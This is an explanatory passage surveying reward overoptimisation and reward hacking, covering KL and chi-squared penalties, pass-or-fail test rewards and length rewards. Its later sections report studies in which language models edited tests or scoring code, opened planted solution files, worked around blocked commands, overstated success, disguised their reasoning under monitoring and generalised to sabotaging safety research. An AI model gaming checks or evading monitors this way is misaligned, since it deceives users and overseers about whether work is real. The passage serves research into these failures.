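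The problem is worse if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. A KL penalty then gives weak protection. Raising the share of those faulty answers from one in 1,000 to one in 10 adds only 0.37 nats to the KL. If the reward model overrates them by enough, the higher score outweighs the penalty. Khalaf and colleagues cite work by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showing that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can still end in reward hacking when errors are heavy-tailed.

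Quality can also fall when the reward model makes no errors about what it measures but leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an agent whose reward covers only some of them. Because resources are limited, the agent can increase the rewarded attributes by reducing the unrewarded ones.

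Suppose an assistant divides 9 units of effort among accuracy, clarity and safety. The true value is the sum of the logarithms of the three amounts, and the proxy is the same sum without the safety term.

| Accuracy | Clarity | Safety | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| 4.49 | 4.49 | 0.02 | 3.00 | −0.91 |

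At first the assistant has more safety than it needs, so moving effort elsewhere raises the true value. After the second row, it gives up more than it gains. Gaining the last 0.23 points of proxy reward lowers the true value by 3.7 points, and the loss has no limit, because the logarithm of safety goes to minus infinity as safety goes to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove exactly when optimising an incomplete proxy without end drives the total value arbitrarily low. With square roots instead of logarithms, the true value in this example would still fall below where it started, but not without limit.

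### More capable agents

So far we have held the agent fixed and increased the optimisation. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's experiment with faulty rewards, varied how capable the agent was. Its nine proxies, spread over four environments, were of three kinds:

- A proxy can contain the right goals with the wrong weights, such as too little weight on smooth driving relative to commuting time.
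- It can use a different quantity for the same idea, such as average speed for commuting time.
- It can measure the right thing over too small an area, such as the traffic on only one road.

The researchers trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. In several settings, the more capable agents earned more proxy reward but less true reward. Sometimes the change was sudden, with agents above a certain capacity behaving qualitatively differently. Testing a reward on small models first can miss this problem, because a smooth trend among small agents doesn't predict the jump.

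Gao and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller model's, and its proxy score exceeded its gold score by almost the same amount. The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, and both models were choosing among ordinary text answers, whereas a larger agent in a traffic simulation may discover a manoeuvre that a smaller one could not carry out.

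*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed proxy defined on outcomes. The paper gives conditions under which this ends in catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. The danger comes from the agent's capability. A robot with an untrained network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless, while a superintelligent robot maximising a random reward would rearrange the world to increase that reward. The paper also proves that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives valuable outcomes, so value again peaks at an intermediate level of capability. The conclusion depends on the assumption that nearly all outcomes are about equally worthless to the designer, which is plausible for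 arbitrary rearrangements of the world but much less so for a chatbot's answers to a riddle.

### Have the curves held for newer models?

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested best-of-n selection on maths word problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, generated n answers to each problem, and a reward model picked the best. Maths answers are right or wrong, so counting the correct picks avoids the weakness of a gold judge. (Developers can also use such a check directly as the reward.) With the main reward model, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent, then fell to 71.5 per cent at n = 512. Two more recent reward models showed the same pattern. On BigBench-Hard, a harder set of non-maths problems, accuracy fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent.

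The exact formulas have less support. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore confirm that quality rises and then falls as d grows, but don't show which of the two formulas is right.

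In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated Gao's set-up with newer models. Their gold judge had 70 billion parameters, the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion, and the number of comparisons, M, ran from 600 to 300,000. They studied how the highest gold score each proxy reached, with n up to 8,192, depends on M, instead of refitting Gao's curves. Gao and colleagues had not managed to describe this dependence cleanly.

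The peak grew in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, this formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, against 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0 per cent, a statistically indistinguishable result, but √(log M) did better for the larger proxies. Either way, the peak rises very slowly with more data, as five hundred times as much data raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent. The √(log M) formula fitted nearly as well when the researchers randomly changed a third of the labels.

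Khalaf and colleagues point out that quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall first and then rise. Which one occurs depends on how true quality varies along the proxy's ranking. In some of their runs, the proxy conflicted with the gold judge from the beginning, and the best choice was not to optimize the model against the proxy at all.

All three recent best-of-n studies used language models of at most 4 billion parameters, so they don't show where the peak lies for the much larger models that companies now deploy.

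### Stopping near the peak

Developers can avoid the decline by stopping optimization early, but the proxy score does not show when quality peaks, because it rises both before and after the peak. They need either a rule for when to stop or an independent measurement of quality.

Many developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had the same effect as stopping training early, because the gold score depended on how far the model had moved from the original and the penalty only made it stop moving sooner. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. A KL limit that works for one model also may not work for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested a training objective that doesn't refer to the original model. At 1 and 6.9 billion parameters, the KL divergence grew without an immediate collapse, but at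 2.8 billion a similar divergence came with severe over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues derive a rule from the amount of data. They treat each answer's quality as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy that has moved by K nats can then gain at most σ√(2K). A second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about any other, so the policy can do no better than to pick the best of those. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the two limits together are

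gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

They conclude that the budget K should grow like log(pM). With M = 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, that is 12.6 nats, or the best of about 800,000 answers. But the procedure they use to prove that such gains are achievable stops improving at log(p√(2M)), which is 6.7 nats, or the best of about 2,100. So the rule gives the rate at which the budget should grow with the data, but it doesn't give the point at which to stop.

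The model also doesn't explain why quality falls, which is what we most want to explain. In the derivation, the proxy is the best possible estimate from the data, so optimising it too far makes quality level off but never fall. A real reward model also has to generalise to answers it has never seen, and it sometimes does so wrongly.

HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to calculate the setting at which further optimisation would no longer improve true quality. For example, it can tune a softer version of best-of-n that picks among the n answers at random but favours those with high proxy scores. At the setting where true quality peaks, higher proxy scores no longer go with higher true quality among the selected answers.

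The method relies on a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold that generally. Suppose the answers in the top 0.1 per cent of the proxy's ranking are good, as are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and all others are worthless. The chance that best-of-n picks a good answer is then 40 per cent at n = 1, 61 per cent at n = 3, 5 per cent at n = 45 and 63 per cent at n = 1,000. There are two turning points, and a search could settle on the wrong one. For best-of-n, the theorem holds if true quality changes direction at most once along the ranking.

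True scores are also expensive to collect. Khalaf and colleagues had a gold model's scores for 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, about 10 million in all. A developer who pays people to rate 200 answers has an 82 per cent chance of missing a flaw that affects one answer in 1,000. A flaw that rare was enough to ruin best-of-n in the example above.

Yu and colleagues try to remove the fall instead of stopping before it. They train a small network on the language model's ordinary answers to predict the output of an inner layer of the reward model. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unlike the ordinary ones, so they subtract a penalty proportional to the error from its reward. With the penalty, accuracy on the maths problems peaked at 82.6 per cent and was still 81.1 per cent at n = 512.

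The method assumes that the reward model misjudges unusual answers, so it penalises a brilliant unusual answer as much as a bad one. On the two harder sets of problems, selecting answers by the penalty alone worked better than combining it with the reward model, and on BigBench-Hard the combination still fell from 18.5 to 11.0 per cent. Part of the gain may come from format. In the one pair of examples Yu and colleagues discuss, the reward model ranked a long wrong answer that ignored the required format above a short correct one that followed it, while the penalty ranked them the other way round.

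Laidlaw and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, and apply it to how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. For every state and action, the χ² divergence squares the change in the share of visits and divides by the old share, so it heavily penalises making rare behaviour more common. If a behaviour goes from one in 1,000 visits to one in 10, the χ² divergence is 9.8, compared with 0.37 for KL.

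This is enough to give a guarantee if the proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under that policy and call their correlation ρ. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward, plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the average of the remainder by at most √χ². For positive ρ it follows that

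true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²)·√χ²) / ρ.

With ρ = 0.6 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of 0.33, but a proxy gain of 0.7 doesn't guarantee any. Heavy tails don't matter here as long as the variances are finite. But the designer needs to know ρ, and calculating it requires some measurements of the true reward.

In tests on several of Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's environments, limiting visits in this way gave a higher true reward than limiting action probabilities. The χ² version was also less sensitive than KL to the strength of the penalty. But such a penalty can be too restrictive. Huang and colleagues' χ²-regularised form of best-of-n prevents the fall in quality but struggles to beat ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n, according to Yu and colleagues, whose paper shares an author, Block, with Huang's.

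Another remedy is to renew the reward model during training. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that letting the person update an incomplete proxy over time can lead to better outcomes. Gao and colleagues calculate what this might be worth for language models. If developers collect new comparisons k times, and a and b stay the same in every round, each round covers a distance of d/k and the total becomes

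d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

The peak moves k times as far out and becomes k times as high. Gao and colleagues say that this can hold only up to some maximum k, but they did not test it.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) doubt that anyone can find the peak in advance. They argue that the errors of a trained system have no known mathematical description, so developers can't distinguish harmless errors from those that become disastrous under strong optimisation. They want a fixed limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose systems. Gao and colleagues successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000 from data up to n = 1,000, which counts against the strongest version of this claim. But they used the same models and the same judge for both ranges, and they caution that the curves may break down once models can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

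## Pass-or-fail tests as rewards for language models

When a program can check a language model's answer, developers don't need a reward model. For a maths problem, the program compares the model's result with the known one. For a coding task, it runs the model's code on a set of test inputs. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, and it has become the main way to train language models that reason at length before they answer. Such a check avoids the errors of a learned reward model, but it covers only what its author thought to test.

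### A near miss earns nothing

In one common training method, group relative policy optimisation, the model writes several answers to the same task and a program gives each one a reward. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

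Suppose a coding task has ten tests, and a program must pass all ten to earn 1. One program works on nine-tenths of all possible inputs, but fails one test and earns 0. Another only returns the expected outputs for the ten test inputs, and earns 1 although it fails on nearly every other input. The reward never falls as the number of passed tests rises, but it is non-monotone in the share of inputs that a program handles correctly, which is what the user cares about. If the ten tests were chosen at random, the first program would pass all ten only 35 per cent of the time, while a program that returns the expected outputs for those tests would always pass.

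If a group contains seven of these near misses and one imitation, the average reward is 0.125. The imitation gets an advantage of +2.65 and each near miss gets −0.38, so training moves the model away from the better programs. If all eight programs fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. On a very hard task, a false pass may be the only thing training can reinforce.

Partial credit, where the reward is the share of tests passed, leaves the advantages at +2.65 and −0.38. The near misses receive 0.9 and the imitation receives 1, but dividing by the standard deviation magnifies this small difference. Partial credit does let the model learn from groups in which no program passes every test. Hiding the tests works better against this particular imitation, which depends on having the test inputs in advance.

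### Passing the checker without finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a reasoning task with the same weakness. The model reads descriptions of some trains and their cars, is told which trains go east, and has to state a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". An ordinary checker only tests whether the answer gives the right result for those same trains, so a list of the eastbound trains by name also passes.

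The researchers added a second checker that renames every train and car but leaves the colours and other features alone. A real rule still works after the renaming, and a list of names fails. They counted a *shortcut* whenever an answer passed the ordinary checker and failed the second one. Each model attempted 1,000 tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the 250 hardest, adding the shortcuts to the correct rules shows what the ordinary checker would have reported:

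| Model | Passes the ordinary checker | Finds a general rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 68% | 44% |
| GPT-5 nano | 77% | 3% |

The ordinary checker ranks these three models in exactly the wrong order. GPT-5 mini also took more shortcuts as its reasoning effort increased, with none over all 1,000 tasks at low effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Some answers contained the list written as a rule.

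Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because none of the models they believed were trained without it took any. That comparison is weaker than it looks. OpenAI has not published how it trained the GPT-5 models, so the researchers had to assume how it did. Two of the three OLMo models, whose training is public, also went through RLVR and took no shortcuts, though a later OLMo version with longer RLVR training took 13. GPT-5 nano alone accounts for about three-quarters of all the shortcuts in the study.

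Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of one 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the ordinary checker and the other with the renaming checker. In the first copy, the scores from both checkers rose together until about step 250. After that, the ordinary checker's score kept rising while the renaming checker's score, which measures real rules, levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second copy, the gap stayed near zero. They did only one run with each checker, on one family of puzzles, but the two runs differed only in the reward. The flaw in the ordinary checker stopped the model from improving further at finding rules but didn't make the model worse at it.

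### Text versions of the grid worlds

Researchers who build the environment can see both the reward and the intended result. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted small grid puzzles from 2017. The agent receives one score, and a second, hidden score measures what the designer wanted. The rewards are points instead of passes, but the training method is the one described above. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

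One puzzle is a small boat race that gives points for moving onto arrow tiles in the right direction. Trained models of every size learned to step on and off a single tile. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, this earned about 22 points, compared with about 50 for completing laps, and the hidden score was near 0.

This resembles the boat in the lagoon, but the cause is different. A larger model that completed laps without any training on the puzzle earned 24 points, so the reward did not favour the loop. The trained models had settled on the first behaviour that earned points and never tried a lap. Çağatan and Zhao call this a failure of exploration. A longer memory, finer credit for individual steps and prompts that encouraged exploration did not fix it in the puzzles where they were tested.

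In another puzzle, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only while a supervisor is present, though the designer never wants the agent to take it. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model's reward and hidden score were both about −62. After training, its reward was about 40 and its hidden score about 25. Çağatan and Zhao emphasise the gap that opened between the two scores, but the hidden score rose by almost 90 points. This was an improvement by the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, which compares the result with the policy before optimisation.

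In a third puzzle, the reward was correct, but the smaller models still learned to walk into water, which ends the episode. They did this because they lost fewer points that way than by wandering around until time ran out.

Çağatan and Zhao also tested larger models without training them on the puzzles. They describe some of the results as specification gaming, but confusion about the task explains these results better. The prompts listed the possible moves but didn't mention a reward, so the models had no score to exploit. In the boat race, GPT-5 mini stepped back and forth and earned only 9 points, far fewer than it would have earned by completing laps. When the researchers told another model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22.

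### Exploitation by models already in use

A model in use normally no longer learns from a reward, but it may still read or guess how its work will be scored and act on that. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes this on software and AI research tasks in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Some models changed the tests or the scoring code, or found an existing answer that the scoring relied on. When asked, they gave answers that correctly identified this as against the user's wishes, so METR rejects the explanation that they had misunderstood the task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's finding that OpenAI's o3 model hacked the reward in 30 per cent of its runs on a set of research tasks called RE-Bench.

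*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, a model has to complete several written tasks, but the description of one task is missing, and the prompt explains that a program will check only for an answer in the right format. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Two settings use coding problems in which one test expects a wrong output, so a fully correct program fails and only one that makes an exception for that test can pass.

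Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every leading model they tried exploited the scoring at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models did so least. The prompts are sometimes ambiguous. One tells the model that a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question will probably score highest, and a model could reasonably take this as a request for that answer. The researchers acknowledge that such ambiguities may remain, but point out that in most settings at least one model had a low rate of exploitation.

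Roth and colleagues planted the shortcuts themselves so that they would not have to judge each case. The models played text games such as Wordle and Tower of Hanoi and could also browse a simulated file system containing shortcuts such as the solution or source code with a bug in it. The software automatically recorded each use of a shortcut. Across 21 games, the 12 models used shortcuts in an average of 17 per cent of runs, ranging from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast.

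For most models and games, the rate rose as the researchers made the task harder by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the tower. Helff and colleagues found the same pattern in their train puzzles. The shortcut's advantage over honest play grows as an honest win becomes less likely.

Memory also affected cheating. Three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier ones. They often played several games before first opening the solution file, but after that they almost always opened it again. Roth and colleagues call this behavior "addictive". A simpler explanation is that the models now knew where to find the answer, so they didn't have to search for it again.

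Not all of this is deliberate. The standard prompts gave the rules of the game but did not forbid opening other files, and the software counted models that opened the solution even if they did so out of curiosity. The rate was highest for the planted bugs, at 35 per cent, but a weak player can trigger one by accident. In some of the written reasoning, however, models acknowledged the rules before breaking them.

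Newer models still do this. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects the year's results:

- METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to exploit the scoring in about 80 per cent of its attempts at an early version of one set of coding tasks.
- The software company Cursor had a model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a coding benchmark. It judged that 63 per cent of the successful solutions had come from retrieving a known fix.
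- Transluce, a research group, looked at real coding sessions with users and classed nearly 2 per cent as severe cases of overstating success or weakening oversight.

These rates can't be compared directly, because each source counted different behaviour on different tasks. That may be partly why the studies disagree on whether more capable models cheat more. Two comparisons Rogero cites found that they generally do, each with one family of models as an exception, while another found the opposite. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face and several other organisations, apparently to cheat on tests.

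### How the behaviour spreads

Training on one set of checks can make a model more likely to exploit other scoring methods. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. All four exploited the eight settings more often afterwards, with relative increases of 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. The effect was strongest on tasks that resembled the training, much of which had used maths and coding problems.

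Some of the increase reflects greater skill, because before reinforcement learning the models often got stuck on harder tasks and never had the opportunity to cheat. The researchers also couldn't tell whether training had rewarded actual cheating or had taught a style of reasoning that leads to cheating later. Rogero describes a more direct test by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which gave o3 conflicting assumptions about what its users wanted and what the grading program would reward. The model strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and did so more as training went on.

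According to Rogero, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) found that models that learned to exploit their training tasks also became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who checked the model only in conversation could wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

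Anthropic had more success with *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer tells the model during training that exploiting the test is acceptable. The exploit then counts as following instructions, so training does not reward the model for defying them. Why this works is still poorly understood. Rogero cites a later study, *Conditional Misalignment* (2026), in which common remedies could hide the bad behaviour until something in the context triggered it again. Anthropic's researchers recommend inoculation prompting only as one protection among several. It also leaves the faulty test in place, so the model still earns reward for solutions that don't work.

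### Do finite tests always leave something out?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that better tests can never remove the problem entirely. They adapt an economic model by Holmström and Milgrom, in which workers neglect the tasks that their employer cannot measure. It has five axioms:

1. The quality of an output has at least two dimensions, such as a program's correctness and its security.
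2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide.
5. When an agent can combine tools, the number of quality dimensions grows at least in proportion to the number of pairs of tools.

The main theorem uses the first four, along with an assumption about how the agent chooses. Let wᵢ be the value of dimension i to the designer and rᵢ its weight in the reward. The agent acts as if its own weights were

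- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension that the evaluation covers,
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for one that it does not.

Here λ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation rather than the designer's aims drives the agent's behaviour. Each dimension improves only with the effort spent on it, with diminishing returns. Wang and Huang prove that the dimensions the evaluation doesn't cover then get less effort than they should, and that the total value is below the best possible.

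For example, an agent has 9 units of effort to divide among a program's correctness, speed and security, which matter equally. The program's value is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts. The tests cover only correctness and speed, each with a reward weight of 1, and λ is 0.5. The agent's weights are then 1, 1 and 0.5, so it spends 4, 4 and 1 units, for a value of 5. Spending 3 units on each would give the highest value, 5.20.

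The theorem compares the agent with an ideal one, so it doesn't show that training made anything worse. If the agent had spent 7 units on speed and 1 on each of the others before training, its value would have been 4.65, and training on even incomplete tests would have raised it.

In real training, the first axiom surely holds for almost any coding task. The second can fail if a formal proof covers everything that matters, as Wang and Huang accept, and the renaming checker came close to that for the train puzzles. In other cases, the second axiom is almost impossible to refute, because the analyst decides what counts as a dimension and can always add another. But the added dimension may matter very little, and the theorem puts no lower limit on the loss.

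The third axiom is loosely true, since training would otherwise do nothing. But the proof requires an agent that finds the best division of effort for its weights, and the agents in Çağatan and Zhao's boat race didn't even find the lap. The fourth is true of computing time, but the dimensions don't always compete for it. For example, careful thought about unusual inputs can make a program both more correct and more secure. Wang and Huang reply that such overlap reduces the neglect but doesn't remove it, though their proof treats the efforts as separate.

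The fifth axiom is plausible. If every pair of tools interacts, ten tools give at least 55 dimensions and 100 give at least 5,050. Testing budgets are unlikely to grow as fast, so the covered share shrinks towards zero. Even in Wang and Huang's own model, this doesn't imply their conclusion that reward hacking grows without bound. In the example above, covering two of the three dimensions loses 3.8 per cent of the ideal value and covering only one loses 5.7 per cent, but covering none loses nothing, because the weights are then equal again. With 100 dimensions and one covered, the loss is 0.5 per cent. The result depends heavily on λ. At λ = 1, the agent would put all its effort into the one covered dimension and lose 90 per cent of the value.

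Wang and Huang also dismiss a single overall score, arguing that one number can cover only one dimension. But one number can depend on many dimensions at once. If the score equaled the true value, the agent in the example would choose the ideal division.

They also conjecture that, beyond some level of capability, an agent might gain more by making its work hard to evaluate than by doing it better. Past that level, a more capable agent would leave the designer worse off, so the outcome would be non-monotone in the agent's capability. They give only a partial argument for this.

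### What better tests, instructions and monitoring achieve

Improving the check has the clearest measured effect. In Helff and colleagues' experiment, the renaming checker reduced a gap of about 3.5 points to almost nothing. The checker worked because the researchers knew exactly what separated a rule from a list and could automatically generate a renamed version of any task. Few real coding tasks have such a simple test. Roth and colleagues also found that models took the planted shortcuts less often when the shortcuts were harder to find.

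Blocking one way to cheat can lead a model to look for another. Rogero reports that the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions that gave agents access to existing solutions, and the agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Rogero concludes that tests that are harder to exploit reduce cheating, but that more capable models find more ways to cheat on difficult tasks.

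Instructions cost less, with uneven results. Rogero reprints METR's rates for one task under different prompts:

| Added instruction | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |

All the rates are multiples of 5, so there may have been as few as 20 attempts per prompt. A 10-point difference would then be only two attempts, so the table doesn't show that any of the instructions helped or hurt. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* also found that o3 often cheated after being told not to.

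Newer models responded better in Roth and colleagues' games, where an explicit ban on hacking lowered the hacking rate for all five models tested, though not to zero. Threatening to replace a model if it lost did not make it cheat much more, and Claude and Gemini cheated less under pressure.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues named the exact exploit in the prompt and told the model not to use it. This brought the rate of exploitation close to zero in the sales setting but had less effect on the coding problems. A developer can write such a ban only for exploits they already know about. The researchers also tried prompts that allowed a model to skip a task it couldn't do. In the setting with the missing description, the rate then fell below 3 per cent for every model except Grok 4, where it fell to 7 per cent. This change was also less effective on the coding problems.

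Developers can also monitor what a model writes while it reasons. METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes tests in which models had clues to the answer. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect this from the reasoning. Simpler exploits may leave less evidence. In a benchmark by Thaman that Rogero cites, models explicitly justified 72 per cent of their exploits in their written reasoning, so a monitor that relied on such statements would have missed more than a quarter.

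Monitoring becomes less reliable if developers use it in the reward. A penalty for suspicious reasoning favors any reasoning that looks innocent, even if the model cheats. Rogero cites OpenAI research in which models trained this way learned to disguise their reasoning while still exploiting the tests.

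## Rewards for the length of an answer

Developers who train language models to reason before they answer often add a reward or penalty based on the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model writes. More reasoning can help with a hard problem, but every token takes time and money to generate, and an answer that exceeds the model's length limit is cut off before its conclusion.

Training without a reward term for length doesn't reliably produce answers of a sensible length. Learned reward models may give long answers higher scores, and rewarding only a correct final answer can make responses longer or shorter. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) rewarded two models only for correct maths answers. Both models' responses grew until they reached a limit of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy fell. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning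 for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), a model rewarded only for the correct True-or-False label shortened its explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50.

### Why neither longer nor shorter is always better

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters with length penalties of different strengths, producing policies with a wide range of average answer lengths. On many of the maths and coding tests, accuracy rose with length and then levelled off or fell. The best 4-billion-parameter policy scored 24.7 per cent on AIME 2024, a maths competition, with about 6,600 tokens per answer. The same model trained without a penalty used more than 12,000 tokens and scored 19.5 per cent. AIME has only 30 problems, so that gap is less than two problems. For the 1.7-billion-parameter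 model, the version trained without a penalty did as well as the best penalised one or slightly better.

The researchers also sampled many answers to each problem and found that the most common answer kept getting more accurate as the reasoning got longer, even where the average answer got worse. Suppose that with short reasoning a model gets six problems in ten right on 90 per cent of its attempts, and the other four on 10 per cent. Its average accuracy is 58 per cent. With long reasoning it gets eight problems right on 65 per cent of attempts and two on 10 per cent, so its average falls to 54 per cent, but a majority vote solves eight problems instead of six. The best length therefore depends on whether the developer will use one answer or take a vote.

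The pattern also appears within a single model. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) ranked several answers to the same question by length. One model's accuracy rose with length and then fell, while another's shortest answers were its best on one set of maths problems. This doesn't prove that length causes the errors, since a model may write more when a question is hard for it. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) gives more direct evidence, because it follows the reasoning step by step and finds that models sometimes reach a correct answer, continue reasoning and end with a wrong one.

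The best length depends on the question and the model. In *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025), reasoning converged during training to longer lengths for harder problems and shorter lengths for more capable models of the same family.

### A schedule that favours short correct answers and long wrong ones

Yeo and colleagues tried to stabilise the length with a reward that depends on it in opposite ways for correct and wrong answers. For an answer of L tokens, let

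c = ½ · (1 + cos(πL / L_max)),

which falls smoothly from 1 at length 0 to 0 at the limit, L_max. The reward is then

r₁ + (r₀ − r₁) · c,

where r₀ is the reward at length 0 and r₁ the reward at the limit. For correct answers the reward falls from 2 to 1, and for wrong answers it rises from −10 to 0. An answer that reaches the limit gets −10. (The formula in the paper's appendix, read literally, swaps r₀ and r₁. This version follows the paper's own definitions.) With the limit of 14,336 generated tokens that the researchers mostly used, the rewards are:

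| Length in tokens | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 2.00 | −10.00 |
| 3,584 | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under 14,336 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 14,336 | −10.00 | −10.00 |

The cosine reward is meant to make a model answer quickly when it can and keep thinking when it is likely to be wrong. On Llama-3.1-8B, it kept answer length and training accuracy steadier than the plain reward did, and Yeo and colleagues also report better benchmark results. With the repetition penalty described below, the best setting raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 50.4 per cent before reinforcement learning to 58.0 per cent. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 84.0 to 85.9 per cent, while training with the plain reward collapsed.

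The length of the reasoning depends heavily on the reward settings. When the researchers made the reward for a correct answer rise with length, answers became much longer. Lowering the reward for correct answers relative to wrong ones also made the reasoning longer, which they interpret as a kind of learned risk aversion. With the rewards in the table, stopping at 7,168 tokens has a positive expected value only if the model has more than a 77 per cent chance of being right. If correct answers earned between 10 and 9 instead, the threshold would be 34 per cent.

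### Padding and the penalty for it

With enough training, the Llama model began lengthening its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of solving them. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which the researchers took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches.

The reward function makes this easy to explain. Suppose the model has a chance p of being right, and extra tokens don't change that chance. Its expected reward is

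p(1 + c) − 10(1 − p)c = p + (11p − 10)c.

A longer answer has a smaller c, so padding raises the expected reward whenever p is below 10/11, or about 91 per cent. A wrong answer padded from 3,584 to 10,752 tokens gains 7.1 points, while a correct one loses only 0.7. This fits the researchers' observation that the pressure towards length and the repetition that came with it were stronger when training accuracy was low.

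The researchers responded by giving a reward of −0.05 to each token in a repeat of any 40-token sequence from earlier in the answer. Before discounting, repeating 200 tokens lowers the reward by 10 points, the most a wrong answer could gain from length. The model trained with this penalty wrote shorter reasoning and did better on the benchmarks than the one trained without it, but the comparison involved only one run of each kind. Padding that rewords earlier steps would not be penalized.

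The penalty worked better when the researchers applied it to the repeated tokens and discounted it, so that it mostly affected the text near the repeat. They also discounted the reward for correctness. At a factor of 0.99 per token, a correct answer 500 tokens away earned less than 1 per cent of the full reward. The model then gave up on approaches too quickly, and its MATH-500 accuracy dropped to 47.9 per cent, below its starting point.

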